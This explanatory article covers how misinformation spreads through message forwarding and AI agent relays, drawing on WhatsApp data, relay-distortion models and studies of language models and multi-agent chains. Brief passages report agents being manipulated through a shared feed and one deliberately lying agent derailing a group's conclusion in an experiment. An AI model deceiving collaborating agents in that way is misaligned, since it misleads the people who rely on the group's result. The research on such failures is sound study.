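In April 2020, WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits so that people could forward a message that had already passed through many chats to only one chat at a time. It said its earlier limits had coincided with a 25% fall in forwards worldwide. Two weeks after the new limit, it reported 70% fewer highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures include true and false messages, so they don't show whether people believed fewer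 false claims.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated forwarding limits on networks of real political groups from Brazil, India and Indonesia. A limit of five slowed messages by up to two orders of magnitude compared with a limit of 256, but highly viral messages still reached everyone. This is hard to avoid in the basic model, because simulated users never lose interest and get a new chance to share at every step. When messages had a limited lifetime, those that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users. At about 50 steps, many users had seen a message but not yet shared it, so the delay could help if somebody used it to check the claim.

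People can also get around the limits. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. WhatsApp labels messages that have been forwarded many times, but 59% of the duplicates of these messages lacked the label. An AI agent that summarises a message and sends the summary as new text would presumably also restart the forwarding count. Forwarding limits may therefore do little in a network where agents rewrite most messages.

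The strictest limit applies only to frequently forwarded messages, which made up about 1% of the content in the Indian and Brazilian samples of *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). Most of the messages it restricts may be harmless. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) reports that a professional fact-checker classified frequently forwarded items from groups in northern India and found 401 pieces of misinformation and 1,149 ordinary items, such as greetings, religious messages and local news. Even with the limits in force, harmful messages travelled through more groups and over longer chains than other messages.

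### Why distance makes messages less reliable

A limit can also change which messages get through. In *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), Jackson, Malladi and McAdams study messages whose meaning may flip each time someone relays them, more often in one direction than in the other. Suppose beetroot juice can't replace the tablets, and the original sources say so. Each relay has a 10% chance of turning "it can't" into "it can" and a 3% chance of doing the reverse. By the earlier formula for relays that drop doubts more often than they add them, the share of messages that are still right is 90% after one relay, 52% after seven, 48% after eight and 28% after twenty. A platform that stopped messages after seven relays would keep the wrong version from outnumbering the right one. In simulations with these error rates, a cap of four or five relays gave people the best chance that most of the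 messages they received were true.

Some platforms can't tell how far a message has travelled, but they can still limit how many people each user may forward it to. Jackson and colleagues show that this also helps, because it raises the share of messages that come from nearby sources. Suppose people have a 20% chance of passing a message to each permitted contact. If they may forward to ten contacts, each additional step away from the receiver contributes twice as many messages as the one before, and distorted messages from far away outnumber the rest. If they may forward to only four, each additional step contributes 20% fewer messages than the one before.

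| Contacts allowed per message | Share of received messages that are true | Number of true messages, compared with a limit of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 21% |
| 3 | 79% | 44% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |

With these numbers, false messages outnumber true ones once the limit exceeds 4.6 contacts. The table also shows that halving the limit from four to two makes the average message more reliable, but people then receive only about a fifth as many true messages.

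Hearing from more sources doesn't solve the problem if they are all many relays away. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person learns almost nothing from long chains if they are slightly unsure how often messages change. After 20 relays, 72% of messages in the example say the juice works even though it doesn't. If the juice did work and the rate of the less common error were 4% instead of 3%, the figure would be 73%. Even if Chloe hears from a million people, she can't tell these two situations apart without knowing the error rates almost exactly.

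The theory assumes that errors arise as people pass a claim along. If the original source is wrong, as the man at Ben's gym was, a short chain passes on the mistake unchanged.

### Counting origins instead of messages

An agent can also pass on where a claim came from. In the earlier example, Chloe started at 10% and tripled the odds with each independent report. Suppose five messages now arrive in a group chat, all originating with the man at the gym. If Chloe's agent counts messages, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:1, a probability of 96%. If it counts distinct origins, they rise only to 1:3, or 25%, and under a rule that requires two sources, the agent does not pass the claim on.

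Counting origins is harder if one message has lost its source. Treating that message as a second origin raises the estimate to 50%, while treating it as another copy keeps the estimate at 25% but could ignore a genuine second report. Messages from the same source can also contain some new information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several rules, from counting every report in full to keeping only the first from each source.

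Language models often fail to make the distinction themselves. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) gave four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims in them were true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
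|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it, since three copies of a report are no worse evidence than one. The models had no other information about these people and accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so the note must have lowered acceptance of both by about the same amount. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is more sensible.

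Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points in one of the two models tested and by 10 in the other.

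Copies are easy to miss once an AI has reworded them. A text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but missed every rewrite when three language models each reworded 200 articles. A second program, which checks whether a report contains new names, recognised most of these rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source. Having each agent pass on the source is therefore much safer than having the last agent try to reconstruct it.

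Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested chains of five agents in which each agent summarised a claim for the next. In some chains, the agents also received a record of the claim's source, evidence and history. When one model did all the relaying, 97% of claims kept their meaning to the end with the record and 63% without it. In a chain of five different models, the figures were 96% and 31%. The record also changed the format of the task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the source information. Cao and Dou point out that the system doesn't verify claims and would preserve a false one just as faithfully.

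Source labels are only useful if they are correct. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models weighted messages differently depending on their claimed source, even when nothing confirmed it. The three accounts in Microsoft's test, which vouched for each other, would have been counted as three separate origins. True sources can also mislead. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, under both majority voting and review by a judge. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent has added itself.

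### Sceptical agents and agents that abstain

A sceptical prompt alone can make agents reject plausible claims along with implausible ones, as Banerjee and Moghaddas's highly sceptical agents did. An agent that checks each claim can be more selective, but only if it has evidence to check against. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which characters move an object, so the agents had to pool their observations to locate it. When every agent was honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. This fell to 14.2% when the agent that knew the final location lied, partly because the group had also lost a truthful witness. In one round of the discussion, agents were asked to check whether their sources were independent, but this didn't prevent the fall.

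The agents could answer "unknown". In the runs where the liar prevented a correct majority, the group was about as likely to agree on the false location as to reach no agreement. Adding observers who had seen nothing themselves made a false consensus less common but didn't help the group find the object. An agent that abstains can therefore limit an error without correcting it, which may be enough to keep Chloe taking her tablets.

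How an agent handles claims it is unsure about can matter as much as its accuracy. In the trial by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 judged 20 true and 20 false headlines. Blocking only the headlines it called false would have stopped 18 false headlines and four true ones. Blocking everything it couldn't confirm would have stopped all 20 false headlines, but also 17 true ones. An agent could instead pass on uncertain claims with a warning, although ChatGPT's expressions of doubt made people in that trial more likely to believe false headlines.

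### How many checking agents, and where

Agents that check claims lower the reproduction number in the same way as people who consult an assistant. If a share *q* of people have an agent that blocks a false claim with probability *s*, the reproduction number falls from *R* to *R*(1 − *qs*). This assumes that a single source is enough to convince everyone else. If agents catch 90% of false claims, 19% of people need one to stop a claim with a reproduction number of 1.2, and 74% need one to stop a claim with a reproduction number of 3.

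These figures assume that the checker doesn't share the mistake it is checking. Suppose an AI made the original error and the checkers run on the same model. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a checker catches only 45% of the first AI's mistakes. More than a third of people then need a checker to stop the slower claim, and the faster one spreads even if everybody has a checker. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models were more likely to adopt an error they already found plausible, which points to the same danger.

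Checkers that run on different models should catch more errors than checkers that all run on the same one. But in Cao and Dou's chains without source records, relaying messages through a mix of models was associated with more distortion, although the fixed order of the models may explain part of this. The safest arrangement may be to relay a message once, as faithfully as possible, and have different models check it in parallel.

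Checkers are most useful at hubs. Among the eight people in the beetroot example, a perfect checker at Ana would lower the reproduction number by 43%, while one at Grace would lower it by 4%. The formula is approximate for such a small network, but the result agrees with Zhang and Krishnamurthy's finding that false statements spread further from central agents.

A hub is also the worst place for a checker that makes mistakes, since a checker there can block true claims for everybody. Even good checkers could stop a true claim if everyone had one. The chatbots that He and colleagues built confirmed 80% to 91% of true headlines. If every agent held back what it couldn't confirm, a true claim's reproduction number would fall from 1.2 to between 0.96 and 1.09, so the claim might die out. If all agents ran on the same model, they would tend to hold back the same claims, so most true claims would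 spread normally but some would hardly spread at all.

### Moderation and corrections

A platform can also check posts centrally. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network that started with 50 AI agents and compared three moderation methods. In the first, agents wrote notes on misleading posts and rated each other's notes. In the second, a separate AI fact-checker removed posts it was confident were false. The third combined the two. The paper reports that moderation suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with true posts.

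The first part of this conclusion depends on the measure used. Moderation made the agents more active overall, and false posts often received more likes, shares and comments. The table shows false posts' share of all engagement; they made up about 10% of all posts.

| Model used for the agents | No moderation | AI fact-checker | Community notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
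| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Community notes lowered the share with all three models, though only slightly with GPT-4o. The AI fact-checker increased it with two of the three.

The fact-checker also classed some true posts as false. In the GPT-4o simulation, only 22% of the posts it classed as false were false. With web search and twice as many posts to review per step, this share rose to 51%, and the checker found 90% of the false posts. Combining both methods worked best with Claude, catching 81% of false posts with no false alarms. True posts far outnumber false ones, so even a fairly accurate checker can make many false alarms. If 10% of posts are false and a checker correctly classifies 90% of both kinds, half of the posts it flags are true.

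These agents weren't a hard test for moderation, because false posts did worse than true ones even without it. *MOSAIC* cites a 2018 study in which false news on Twitter spread faster and further than true news. Choi and colleagues' findings about simulated people are another reason not to apply the percentages to human users.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tested corrections on agents that were much easier to mislead. General precautions in place from the start were less effective than refutations of the specific claim or corrections by the platform after it had spread. At best, the measures reduced acceptance of the false belief from 84.4% to 27.8%.

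A platform can show a correction to everyone at once, but a correction that starts with one person has to spread like any other message. If its reproduction number is 0.8, it reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people, however far the false claim has spread. It may also come too late, since about 80% of the WhatsApp images that Melo and colleagues tracked in more than one group circulated for no more than two days. These studies didn't follow a false claim and its correction through the same network, so they don't show how often a correction catches up with the claim. A shared assistant can give the correction directly to everyone who asks about the claim. Reaching many people at once also helps when a group's agreement would otherwise lead corrected members to return to the false belief.

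### What true warnings lose

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that a batch of blood-pressure tablets is contaminated, and each person who receives the warning has a 30% chance of believing it, twice the chance for the beetroot claim. If each believer forwards it to 20 people, the reproduction number is 6, and the warning reaches 1,000 believers in four rounds. If each believer forwards it to only five, the reproduction number is 1.5, and the same spread takes 15 rounds. The limit that stops the false claim therefore only slows the warning, but people who take the tablets in the meantime could still be harmed. A true warning that was no more convincing than the beetroot claim would die out under the same limit.

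High thresholds can prevent learning altogether. *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2011) models people who keep receiving evidence about which of two options is better. They switch only if the evidence favours the other option and the share of their contacts who have already chosen it is large enough to meet a threshold. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, about 70% of people start with the better option. The table shows what happens when everyone can see everyone else's choice.

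| Share of contacts needed to switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% | People keep switching in both directions, and about 70% are right at any time |
| 50% | Everyone ends up with the better option |
| 80% | Nobody switches, and 70% stay right |

With a threshold of 50%, people can switch to the better option because enough others have chosen it, but misleading evidence can't make them switch to the worse one. In general, everyone learns the better option if the threshold lies between 1 − *p* and *p*, where *p* is the probability that the evidence is right. This range is narrow when the evidence is poor. It was wider in networks where people saw only a few nearby contacts, so sparse local links can help a population learn. But these links also slow the spread of a warning that people would accept from a single source, as happened in the ring of close contacts.

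An agent can apply different thresholds to different messages. It could wait for a second origin before passing on an anonymous health claim, but forward a pharmacist's warning at once. It would need a reliable way to check that the warning came from a pharmacist, because otherwise anyone could pose as one to get a false claim forwarded immediately.
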